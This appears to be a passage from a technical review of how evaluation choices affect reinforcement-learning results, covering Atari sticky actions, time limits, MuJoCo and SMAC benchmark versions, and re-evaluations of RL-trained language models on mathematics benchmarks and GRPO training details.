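The original Atari console had no source of randomness. In almost every game, the emulator starts in the same state, and the same moves always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorizing a sequence of moves, without looking at the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which records the sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for improvements. They then introduced sticky actions. At every frame, with a probability of 25 percent, the emulator repeats the previous move instead of executing the new one. A new move starts immediately 75 percent of the time, one frame late 19 percent of the time, and later than that 6 percent of the time. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two probabilities, which would make long delays common.)

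They trained both algorithms for 50 million frames on five games, with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6909 | 308 | 3501 | 3123 |
| Beam Rider | 1132 | 428 | 4687 | 4552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1397 | 1431 |
| Space Invaders | 1432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

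On Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN when the games were deterministic and far lower with sticky actions, though neither algorithm had changed. This is strong evidence that the old harness could reward memorization.

Sticky actions were also supposed to leave the games equally difficult for agents that don't memorize, but the evidence for this is weaker. DQN's score barely changed on four of the five games and fell 11 percent on Asterix. A third algorithm, which used hand-designed features instead of a neural network, scored lower on all five, by up to 19 percent. On Breakout, which was not among the five, Nagarajan and colleagues' DQN averaged 147 without sticky actions and 29 with them.

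Other ways of adding randomness have drawbacks. Many harnesses begin each game with up to 30 idle frames, but the game is deterministic after that, so the Brute still does well. On Freeway the idle frames have no effect. Replacing some moves with random ones is harsher than sticky actions, because in Q\*bert a single wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can correct itself at the next opportunity.

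#### The reporting rules and current practice

Besides sticky actions and game-over endings, Machado and colleagues proposed three rules for Atari experiments:

- Measure training in frames, including skipped ones. With a fixed number of episodes, an agent that plays well gets more training data because its games last longer.
- Choose hyperparameters on a few training games and test on the others.
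- Report the average score of the last 100 training episodes at several points, such as 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

The last rule replaces the common practice of reporting the best policy found during training. On the game Centipede, the algorithm with hand-designed features reached a high score early and then collapsed. DQN's best score was much lower, but its performance was more stable. A table of best scores would not show this difference in stability.

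Atari papers from 2025 and 2026 follow these rules only in part. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses sticky actions and game-over endings, averages the final three evaluations instead of choosing the best, and lets the agent use all 18 joystick moves. According to the paper, most research with sticky actions still removes moves that do nothing in a particular game, which should make learning easier. In Phoenix, for example, this leaves eight moves.

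*Optimistic Policy Regularization* combines sticky actions and all 18 moves with idle starts and its unusual frame skip. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) also uses idle starts, but ends training episodes when the agent loses a life. Reward clipping remains common, and *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it with frame stacking and frame skipping as part of the standard set-up. Four papers are too few to show how common each choice is, but their scores can't go into one table without adjustment.

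Training length is another harness setting. Korkmaz found in large-scale experiments that the ranking of algorithms with little data does not predict their ranking with a lot of data. The choice of tasks also matters, as it does with offline datasets. DQN and Rainbow can swap ranks depending on which Atari games a researcher includes.

### Running out of time

A time limit can end an episode that would otherwise have continued. Gymnasium calls this truncation, and uses termination for an ending that depends on the state of the task, such as a fall. The distinction matters because many algorithms train their value estimates toward a target of

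reward + discount × estimated value of the next state

As explained earlier, the next state's value should be zero after a termination and the algorithm's own estimate after a truncation. Suppose an agent in CartPole has learned to balance the pole indefinitely. It earns 1 per step with a discount of 0.99, so the true value of a balanced pole is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. When time runs out, the two treatments give

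as truncation: 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100

as termination: 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

The agent doesn't observe how much time is left, so the same balanced pole has a target near 100 at most steps and a target of 1 at the last step. If the limit is T steps and the pole always looks the same, the estimate v settles where v = 1 + 0.99 × (1 − 1/T) × v. This gives about 83 with a 500-step limit and about 67 with a 200-step limit. One wrong target per episode lowers the estimate by a sixth or a third because the algorithm uses the same estimate to compute its other targets.

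Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of time limit. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. If the limit only serves to restart training from varied positions, the algorithm should still use its value estimate when time runs out. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car race. A driver who knows the race ends after the last lap can cross the finish line at a speed that would cause a crash moments later. A driver trained to keep going will take the last corner more carefully and finish with a lower score.

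Pardo and colleagues tested the first remedy, giving the agent the remaining time, with PPO on MuJoCo tasks, using ten seeds per task. It raised scores on several tasks. On Walker2d and Humanoid, ordinary PPO did about as well at first and then leveled off. As an agent improves, it falls less often and reaches the time limit more often, so it meets more of the contradictory targets. On Hopper with a 300-step limit, agents given the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward just before the end, which gained distance but left them falling.

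For the second remedy, the researchers trained Hopper agents on episodes of at most 300 steps but used the value estimate when an episode reached that limit. An agent trained this way could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, and did much better in these long tests than agents trained with ordinary PPO.

Mishandling time limits can also make an algorithm look sensitive to a hyperparameter. An earlier study found that a large replay buffer slows learning if its size is not tuned carefully. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in a small grid world with 30 seeds, then corrected how the time limit was handled. Learning became faster, and the buffer's size made almost no difference.

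Newer libraries make the error easier to avoid, as long as the training code uses the information they provide about how an episode ended. Gymnasium returns separate signals for termination and truncation, and so does *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library for running environments on GPUs. *Jaxnasium* also saves the last observation of every episode. Environments usually restart automatically during training, so without that saved copy the algorithm would calculate the final value from the first observation of the next episode. Gymnax, an older library of the same type, has separated the two signals only since version 1.0. The *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) uses the discount instead. In all but one of its tasks, the discount stays at 1 even on the last step, which means more reward would have followed.

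### One robot, three Hoppers

Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite each have their own version of Hopper, both simulated in MuJoCo. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) asked whether an algorithm that does well on one version also does well on the other.

In Gym, the robot earns a bonus for staying upright and another for moving forward, and receives a small penalty for large motor forces. The episode ends when it falls. The Control Suite's robot has an extra joint in its torso. Its reward lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the robot falls at the start and earns nothing afterward. The researchers added a third variant, Gym's Hopper without the early ending, to test how much that rule matters.

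One experiment compared three algorithms, training each with 30 seeds. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of the environment. On the standard Gym task, MBPO and ALM matched or outperformed SAC. On the Control Suite's version, SAC did poorly, and the other two earned almost no reward. If a paper used only one of these benchmarks, its choice would determine whether SAC or the model-based algorithms looked better.

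Removing early termination from the Gym version hurt MBPO but left SAC and ALM with similar returns, so early termination explains only part of the reversal. The body and the reward also differ between the suites, and the study did not separate their effects. All three algorithms first appeared in papers that used the Gym version, which may have favored design choices that suit it. TD-MPC2, a newer model-based algorithm, does well on the Control Suite's Hopper, so the problem is not model-based learning in itself.

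The harness also affected a fourth algorithm, DIAYN, which ignores reward and tries to learn a set of distinguishable skills. In the original paper, where episodes could end early, the Hopper learned various ways of moving. On the Control Suite's version, it mostly learned different motionless poses. Poses are easy to tell apart, and without early endings nothing discourages the agent from lying on the ground. The claim that DIAYN discovers useful movements therefore depends partly on the early-ending rule, which isn't part of the algorithm's mathematics.

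### Same name, different version

The MuJoCo tasks have gone through six versions since 2016. Until version 5, the two-legged Walker2d had the unequal feet mentioned earlier, with a friction of 0.9 on the right and 1.9 on the left. Some tasks were supposed to penalize the robot for hard contacts, but the penalty was always zero. According to the Farama Foundation, agents learn faster in version 5 because they no longer receive the "healthy" reward after a fall. Its announcement doesn't include the size of the change in scores, so a researcher can't convert an old result and has to rerun the older algorithm.

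A version number may also leave parts of the task unspecified. According to the Farama Foundation documentation, Walker2d-v5 lets users change the reward weights and the conditions that end an episode. Naming the task without listing these options specifies it fully only if the experiments used the defaults.

A new simulator release can change how a task behaves even when the task's name stays the same. In Pusher-v4, a robot arm has to push an object to a target. Users in a discussion thread, GitHub's *[Question] Problems with Collisions in Pusher-v4*, ran the task with several releases of MuJoCo and found that collisions stopped working in release 3.0.0, so the arm could pass through the object. MuJoCo's developers attributed the problem to the task's description of the robot, not to the simulator. Two papers could therefore both report Pusher-v4 scores even though the arm could touch the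 object in only one paper's experiments.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one soldier in a small battle, has a similar problem. Researchers use different releases of the game StarCraft II, mainly 4.6.2 and 4.10, and regard the older one as harder. *HAVEN* (2021) uses 4.6.2 and says the difference in releases may explain why some of its baseline scores don't match published ones. *AIR* (2024) warns that results from different releases are not always comparable.

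It is less clear whether the ranking of algorithms also changes. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) predicts no significant change but doesn't test this. *RiskQ* (2023) includes experiments on both releases, and its new algorithm still did well on the later one, but that check covered only one battle scenario. A proper test would train the same algorithms on both releases across many scenarios, which none of these papers does.

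### What a shared harness gains and costs

A shared harness lets researchers compare a new algorithm with an old one under the same conditions. If two groups use the same game version, frame skip, time limit and scoring rule, these cannot explain a difference between their results. Without a shared harness, every group has to rerun all the older algorithms itself.

The drawback is that everyone's results share the harness's quirks. Papers that use Walker2d would all report results for a robot with one slippery foot, and running more seeds would not reveal it. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, found a more serious example in SMAC, whose battles always began with the same units in the same positions. They trained two leading algorithms in which each agent received only its own identity and the number of steps that had passed.

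In several scenarios, these nearly blind agents won as often as agents with normal vision. At least one of the two algorithms learned a good policy in 10 of SMAC's 14 scenarios. Researchers had used SMAC to study how teammates coordinate when each sees only part of the battle, but agents could win many battles by repeating a fixed sequence of moves, much as the Brute did on Atari.

Ellis and colleagues' replacement, SMACv2, randomizes the teams and starting positions, and the nearly blind agents no longer succeed. But randomization also makes some teams so unequal that no algorithm could win every battle. Researchers also have to start a new set of baselines, as they do after any repair to a benchmark.

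Another problem with popular suites is that researchers choose algorithms and settings that work on them. Machado and colleagues wanted researchers to tune on some games and test on others for this reason, but *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* reports that this separation has become less common.

### Turning scores into rankings

In the August 2026 blog post *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Eugene Vinitsky argues that the field lacks both good statistics and an agreed procedure for ranking algorithms from benchmark results. As a result, he argues, knowledge doesn't accumulate, and researchers still use variants of PPO after about a decade of supposedly better methods.

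Vinitsky argues that hardly anyone needs an agent that plays Atari, so a paper's benchmark results matter to readers only if they predict performance on some other problem, which he calls the "hidden challenge problem". Computer vision had an advantage because its main benchmark resembled the problems people wanted to solve. Reinforcement learning is meant to work on almost anything, and a reader can't tell from an Atari table whether a method will help with a robot. PPO has already worked in games, robotics and language models, so it is a reasonable choice. According to Vinitsky, other techniques have become standard only when they came with a famous success.

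The Hopper experiments support his premise. If a ranking doesn't carry over from one simulated Hopper to another, readers have little reason to expect it to hold on a real machine. His explanation for PPO's survival is harder to assess, because he presents no data on how researchers choose algorithms. PPO's good documentation and presence in every major library could also account for it.

Vinitsky proposes testing on a very large number of tasks and adopting changes that beat the previous best under an agreed ranking rule. This would take a lot of compute, and he acknowledges that even 50 seeds may not be enough for a significant result. He therefore favors projects such as PufferLib, which rewrites environments in efficient C code so that an ordinary research group can run many of them.

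Vinitsky concedes that the fast tasks are still stand-ins and may not resemble the problem a reader cares about. He also concedes that they favor algorithms that spend most of their run time on simulation. PPO constantly needs fresh experience, so a faster simulator helps it a great deal. SAC and DQN reuse stored experience and spend more of their time updating networks, which a faster simulator doesn't speed up. Vinitsky has no solution for such methods, so his proposal might strengthen PPO's position for reasons unrelated to how well it learns.

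Researchers also disagree about whether rankings should be the goal. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* recommends analyzing each game separately and paying less attention to overall scores, and Jordan and colleagues would put more effort into experiments that explain how algorithms work. Vinitsky would presumably reply that a practitioner still has to choose one algorithm. A very large suite would make that choice less dependent on the peculiarities of any single game, but it would not remove errors that all the tasks share. For example, if the training code treats every time limit as a failure, adding a thousand more tasks with time limits will repeat the error in each of them.

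## Re-evaluating language models trained with reinforcement learning

Researchers can retest a language model without training it again, whereas testing an algorithm on a different version of the Hopper task means training new agents. Developers often publish a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a trained model's weights, and others can run it through a different benchmark harness. Any change in the score then comes from the harness or from chance. Studies that do this usually have only one checkpoint per training method, so they can't show whether the method would work as well with a new training seed.

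### From a question to a score

A popular test is AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. The harness puts each problem into a prompt template, which adds instructions and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The template often includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command.

Small differences in the evaluation set-up can change a model's score. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models of four sizes with 64 samples per question. Rerunning an identical set-up changed the scores by at most 1.4 points. Moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed them by less than 2 points, and using another copy of the AIME problems, which described the figures differently, changed them by up to 3.9 points. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice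 science test, some harnesses always make the correct answer option A. Moving it to another position changed scores by more than 5 points in most cases.

The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The temperature T controls how random each choice is:

probability of token i ∝ exp(zᵢ / T)

where zᵢ is the model's raw score for that token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, they have 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the model always takes the likelier one. A second setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The harness also sets a token limit, and an answer that reaches it before giving a result usually counts as wrong.

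Next, a program called an answer extractor looks for the final answer in the text and compares it with the answer key. Some extractors read only the box, while others also accept a sentence such as "The answer is B".

Because sampled answers vary, most harnesses sample several answers to each question. Pass@1 is the average success rate of single attempts, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 30 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 0.30 on it and a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. Pass@k can be noisier than pass@1. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B's eight-sample average varied by 1.4 points across three evaluation seeds, while its pass@8 varied by 6.7.

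Extra samples help only if they differ. Zhu and colleagues asked each question 16 times with the same fixed seed. For the smallest model, the score never changed after the first sample in 37 of 48 such experiments.

### Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-evaluation

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of these settings. It tests nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH-500 (500 problems), varying one part of the harness at a time.

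Hochlehnert and colleagues first ran each model with 20 evaluation seeds. Each question on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points, so a little luck changes the score visibly. The paper reports a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but most of the AIME 2024 standard deviations in its results table are between 2 and 8. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between a model's best and worst seeds. They recommend averaging at least ten seeds on tests this small.

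More seeds don't make up for having few questions, just as they don't make up for having few maps in Reveron-Fonseca's grid world. The 1.5B model that most of the study's methods started from solved 28.7 percent of AIME 2024. If someone drew 30 new problems of the same kind and ran the model once, the score would have a standard deviation of √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.3 points. Sampling noise alone has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so, because variances add, the choice of questions contributes a standard deviation of about 6.7 points.

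Changing the temperature altered scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p altered them by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable results. The paper recommends using the best temperature for each model, which gives each one a small tuning budget. With eleven temperatures and ten seeds each, picking the highest average would add about 2.4 points to this model's score even if temperature had no effect. Low token limits also reduced scores, and models trained to follow instructions did worse without their usual prompt template.

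#### Software and hardware

Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two evaluation frameworks, lighteval and evalchemy, by running two models in both. Their text describes the differences as generally 1 to 2 points, but in their table one model scored 26.6 in both frameworks and the other scored 22.2 in one and 17.7 in the other. With three seeds per score and a standard deviation of about 3, a gap of 4.5 points could be due to chance, so the test is weak evidence for or against a difference between the frameworks.

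They also ran the same models on five computer clusters. AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 percent for an OpenRS model and 6 percent for a 7B model. Sampling noise probably explains part of this, since even on identical machines, the highest and lowest of five averages, each over ten seeds, would typically differ by about 4 points.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) separated hardware effects from sampling noise by using greedy decoding, which in theory always gives the same answer. They tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these set-ups, the standard deviation of a 7B reasoning model's AIME 2024 score was 9.15 points with the common 16-bit format BF16 and zero with the 32-bit format FP32.

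The cause is the same rounding that made Nagarajan and colleagues' identically seeded DQN agents diverge. In one example, a model's two most likely next words were "know" at 49.75 percent and "have" at 43.91 percent. On another set-up, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. Once one word differs, the rest of a long solution can differ too. The hardware therefore acts much like an extra random seed. On the larger MATH-500, the standard deviation was only about 1 point.

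Changing the number format alone has a similar effect. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different outputs from two 16-bit formats on identical hardware. Recomputing only the near-tied choices in 32-bit precision made more outputs match and added about 4 percent to the delay, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more.

#### What happened to the published gains

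Hochlehnert and colleagues then scored a larger set of models on six mathematics tests in one harness, using ten seeds for the three small tests and three seeds for the others. Many of the RL models started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. Others started from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The table shows a selection, with averages calculated from the published scores.

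| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | starting point | 28.7 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| Open-RS3 | RL | 29.7 | 24.7 | 48.0 |
| STILL-3 | RL | 34.7 | 24.0 | 50.3 |
| FastCuRL | RL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | 37.0 | 30.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | starting point | 20.7 | 8.7 | 32.7 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | RL | 28.0 | 8.8 | 43.4 |
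| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | instruction tuning | 15.7 | 10.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | starting point | 3.3 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 19.7 | 15.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | instruction tuning | 12.3 | 7.3 | 37.2 |

The paper concludes that most RL variants of R1-Distill brought no meaningful improvement and that only DeepScaleR's gains were robust. The OpenRS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, scored about the same as before RL training.

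The case for singling out DeepScaleR is weaker. FastCuRL's average was nearly the same, and its lead over R1-Distill on AIME 2024 was 3.7 standard errors. The paper discounts FastCuRL because its gain on AIME 2025 was smaller. In one of the paper's charts, the newer models' improvements also fall within the range of R1-Distill's individual runs. That test is too strict because the models' scores are averages of ten runs, with a standard error of only about 1.5 points.

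Reinforcement learning clearly improved base models. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that ordinary instruction tuning still did better in every case except Open-Reasoner-Zero. But Oat-Zero-7B also had a slightly higher average score than the instruction-tuned version of its base model.

The paper also reports that RL models overfit, citing their lower scores on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. A drop alone is weak evidence, since the newer test is harder. R1-Distill's score fell by 6.4 points and DeepScaleR's by 6.7. Oat-Zero-7B is a better example of overfitting, because it gained 7.3 points over its base model on the 2024 problems and almost nothing on the 2025 ones.

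### Published scores and matched budgets

A position paper by Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argues that many reported RLVR gains mix better reasoning with other changes. One is an unequal number of attempts, as when a paper reports pass@k for the trained model and pass@1 for the base model. Tu and colleagues scored published checkpoints again with one prompt family, one answer checker and 32 samples per question. Three of their models also appear in Hochlehnert and colleagues' study, which allows a comparison on AIME 2024:

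| Model | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | – | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

The two teams agree that Open-RS3 gained little or nothing and that DeepScaleR gained 7 or 8 points. STILL-3's 6-point gain in the first study almost disappears in the second, which supports Hochlehnert and colleagues' decision not to count it.

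When Tu and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published scores, eight fell and six rose, and the average drop was about 2 points. They say that several widely cited gains shrink or disappear under matched conditions, but these results can't show that, because they compare each trained model's new score with its published one and leave out the starting models.

An appendix to the paper does score both and shows clear gains. R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 49.5 over six tests. DeepScaleR averaged 55.6, and ProRL, which had longer RL training from the same starting point, averaged 61.7. Two RL models that started from the 7B version of R1-Distill averaged between 70 and 71, compared with 64.2 for the 7B version itself.

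Tu and colleagues also warn that RL can make a model answer questions it would previously have declined. On a test of factual knowledge, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 left 81. Accuracy on the questions both models attempted rose from 27.5 to 34.6 percent, so R1's improvement did not come only from attempting more questions. A harness that reports only the share of correct answers can't separate better accuracy from more attempts.

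A third concern is that models may have seen the test questions in training. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80 percent of each problem's text and asked them to complete the problem and solve it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer for 58 percent of MATH-500 but for none of AIME 2025, which is newer. A Llama model gave the right answer for 2.8 percent of MATH-500. AIME problems are harder, which could explain part of Qwen's drop between the two benchmarks, but not the difference between the two models on MATH-500.

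To address these problems, the paper proposes a minimum standard. Researchers would give both models the same number of attempts and plot accuracy against that number. They would also use at least three seeds, report unanswered questions and how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and include a test set that shows no sign of memorization.

### Were the starting scores too low?

An RL gain can look large because a paper reports too low a score for the starting model. In the 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL for language models. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with the developer's official figure or with Hochlehnert and colleagues' results. Most of the papers reported starting scores markedly lower than those figures, and in quite a few cases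 even the trained model scored below them.

*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, surprised readers by reporting that even random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards added 21.4 points on MATH-500, and correct rewards added 28.8. The paper's starting score was about 49 percent, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 percent for the same model. If the published scores for the trained models are correct, the gain from correct rewards shrinks to about 14 points and the gain from random rewards to about 6.

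Chandak and colleagues suspect that the causes are prompts that don't suit the model, poor answer extraction, unsuitable temperatures and short token limits. If so, RL may mainly have taught the models to cope with the harness, and a better prompt could achieve the same without training. Some of the official Qwen scores came from prompts with worked examples, which the RL papers may not have used. Chandak and colleagues accept that comparing RL results with these scores is not fully fair, but argue that RL should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

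A reader objected that the essay's evidence was equally consistent with a better harness adding 15 points to every score, before and after training, in which case the gain from correct rewards would still be 28.8 points. The authors agreed that it would be best to evaluate all the models in one set-up, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers hadn't released their checkpoints. They added that if changing the settings alone can raise accuracy, it is doubtful that RL improved reasoning.

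The objection is sound. The essay shows that the published gains are unreliable, but without the trained models it can't show how large the real gains were.

### Which model benefits from a better harness?

Two 2026 studies tested the reader's alternative on other models, for which both the starting and the trained checkpoints were public. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, ran DeepScaleR and R1-Distill-1.5B on the same 1,000 problems with three token limits:

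| Token limit | R1-Distill answers cut off | DeepScaleR answers cut off | DeepScaleR's lead in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points |

Raising the token limit helped the starting model far more than DeepScaleR, because the starting model wrote longer answers. Most of DeepScaleR's 19-point lead at 8,000 tokens came from finishing its answers within the limit. That is useful to someone limited to 8,000 tokens, but it is not evidence that the model can solve more problems. A low limit can also bias the comparison against RL models. On programming tasks with a limit of 2,000 tokens, they ran out of space more often than the starting model and scored below it.

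Yang also compared models given equal numbers of attempts on 1,060 competition problems that don't overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. With one attempt and a limit of about 32,000 tokens, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 7.6 points. It was reliably ahead with up to 10 attempts and reliably behind with 61 or more. ProRL showed the same pattern. Two 7B models, AceReason-Nemotron and Skywork-OR1, gained 5.3 and 3.7 points with one attempt and showed no reliable loss with up to 128. Hochlehnert and colleagues had found no consistent loss when models were given repeated attempts, but they tested only up to ten.

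Such comparisons need many problems. For one comparison, Yang estimated that 4,000 problems with 128 answers each would detect the later loss 88 percent of the time, while the same computation spent on 1,000 problems with 512 answers each would detect it only 49 percent of the time.

The second study, by Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, kept the models' written answers and changed only the extractor. Lyu used multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, where researchers take a gain as a sign that mathematical training carries over to other subjects. On 500 school science questions, an extractor that reads only the box showed a gain of 30.6 points from RL. A second extractor, which also reads answers stated in the text, found 9.8 points in the same outputs. The share of the gain due to format is

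(30.6 − 9.8) / 30.6 = 68%

The share was 82 percent across four pairs of 7B models and three tests. RL had mostly changed where the models wrote their answers, moving them into the box. The share was 77 percent when Lyu had other language models read a sample of the answers instead.

These percentages do not correct published results, because Lyu wrote the prompts and chose to apply box-reading extractors to tests that the extractors' developers hadn't used them for. With another public extractor, which also looks for letters in the text, the gain on the same science questions was only 1 point.

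The finding also does not extend to all mathematics scores. On MATH-500 and the easier test GSM8K, both the base and the RL models put nearly all their readable answers in a box, and extractors that read only the box showed almost no format gain. But Lyu's prompts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B always asked for a box, so a paper that used a different prompt could still have missed correct answers from the base model.

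In these two studies, correcting the harness raised the starting model's score more than the trained model's, but the size of the effect depended on the models, the test and the prompt. Neither study found the flat increase that the reader had suggested.

### Larger and newer models

The weak RL results in Hochlehnert and colleagues' study come from open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, many of which had already learned from a much stronger reasoning model. Evidence from bigger open models suggests that RL does help at larger scale, which the weak results do not rule out. In Tu and colleagues' harness, Qwen2.5-32B's average score rose from 38.1 to 57.3 after RL training with the DAPO method. Lyu compared the same base and trained models on multiple-choice tests and attributed only about 2 percent of the gain to format (interval −18.5 to 19.9 percent). The base model already boxed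 its answers when asked. Yang found that another RL recipe, SimpleRL-Zoo, raised pass@1 by 14 to 15 points for base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the token limit cut off fewer than 2 percent of their answers.

Evaluations of newer models also go beyond mathematics. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports on five RL checkpoints of an Nvidia model. Second runs reproduced the main gains, including 8.6 points on software tasks held out from training and 11.6 points on following complex instructions.

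Other coding benchmarks showed no clear gain. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, run in a different harness, the score went from 65.8 to 67.4 (the 95 percent interval for the change was −2.2 to 5.4 points). On SWE-bench Verified it went from 73.3 to 72.8. Harness and settings still mattered for this newer model. On the DeepSWE benchmark, its scores after RL ranged from 10.7 to 27.5 percent across five combinations of harness, reasoning effort and limits. The original model was not run on DeepSWE, so those scores can't show whether RL helped there.

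## Controlled training runs on language models

To learn whether a training method would work again, researchers have to retrain the model with several seeds, changing one thing at a time. This is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

### How GRPO updates a model

GRPO, the usual algorithm in this work, begins each round by sampling a group of answers to the same question from the current model. A program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). The advantage of answer g is

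A_g = (R_g − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where R_g is the answer's reward and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

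The update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. For each token, standard GRPO maximizes

min[ r × A, clip(r, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) × A ]

where r is the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. With A = 1.73 and δ = 0.2, raising r from 1 to 1.2 raises this term from 1.73 to 2.08, and raising it further gains nothing. Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy.

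The batch size is the number of questions times the number of answers to each, but papers don't always make clear whether the figure they report counts questions or answers. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, borrowed a recipe with an "effective batch size of 8" and could not tell whether that meant eight questions or eight answers. With eight answers per question, the first reading makes the batch eight times as large as the second.

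The name GRPO leaves much else open. Chaudhry trained a model on counting puzzles. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, used mathematics problems, and Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO ...*, trained an agent to operate web pages. All three call their algorithm GRPO:

| Choice | Singh and colleagues | Gan and colleagues | Chaudhry |
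|---|---|---|---|
| Divides advantages by the standard deviation | yes | no | yes |
| Clipping | none | r between 0.80 and 1.28 | no effect, with one update per batch |
| Weight of each token | equal | depends on the length of its segment | equal |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 to 0.00002 | 0.00005, for a small set of added weights |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more relative weight. With the division, a lone correct answer among eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for a correct answer in an evenly split group. Without it, the advantages are 0.875 and 0.5. Token weights matter when answers differ in length. If the code averages within each answer first, each token in a wrong 900-token answer gets a ninth of the penalty of a token in a wrong 100-token answer, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers.

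At a low learning rate, weight updates can be so small that rounding erases them. When Singh and colleagues took one training step on a small model whose weights they stored in the 16-bit format BF16, 87 percent of the weights did not change for this reason. They therefore stored the weights in 32 bits. A program that keeps only 16-bit copies would hardly train most of the model at such a low learning rate.

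### Equal updates, equal tokens or equal time

Singh and colleagues carried out 1,668 training runs on six models. They first examined dense rewards, which are meant to credit the good steps in an answer separately from the bad ones. Their main version cuts each answer at five places and has the model write four continuations from each cut. If one of four continuations succeeds from the cut before a segment and three of four succeed from the cut after it, the segment earns a credit of 0.5.

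After the same number of updates on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the dense reward led plain GRPO by 1.5 points, but its continuations used 91 percent of all generated tokens. With equal token budgets, plain GRPO made 584 updates and the dense reward made 50, and the dense reward finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points behind. Comparing the methods only at equal updates would therefore have favored the one that did worse with equal tokens and equal training time.

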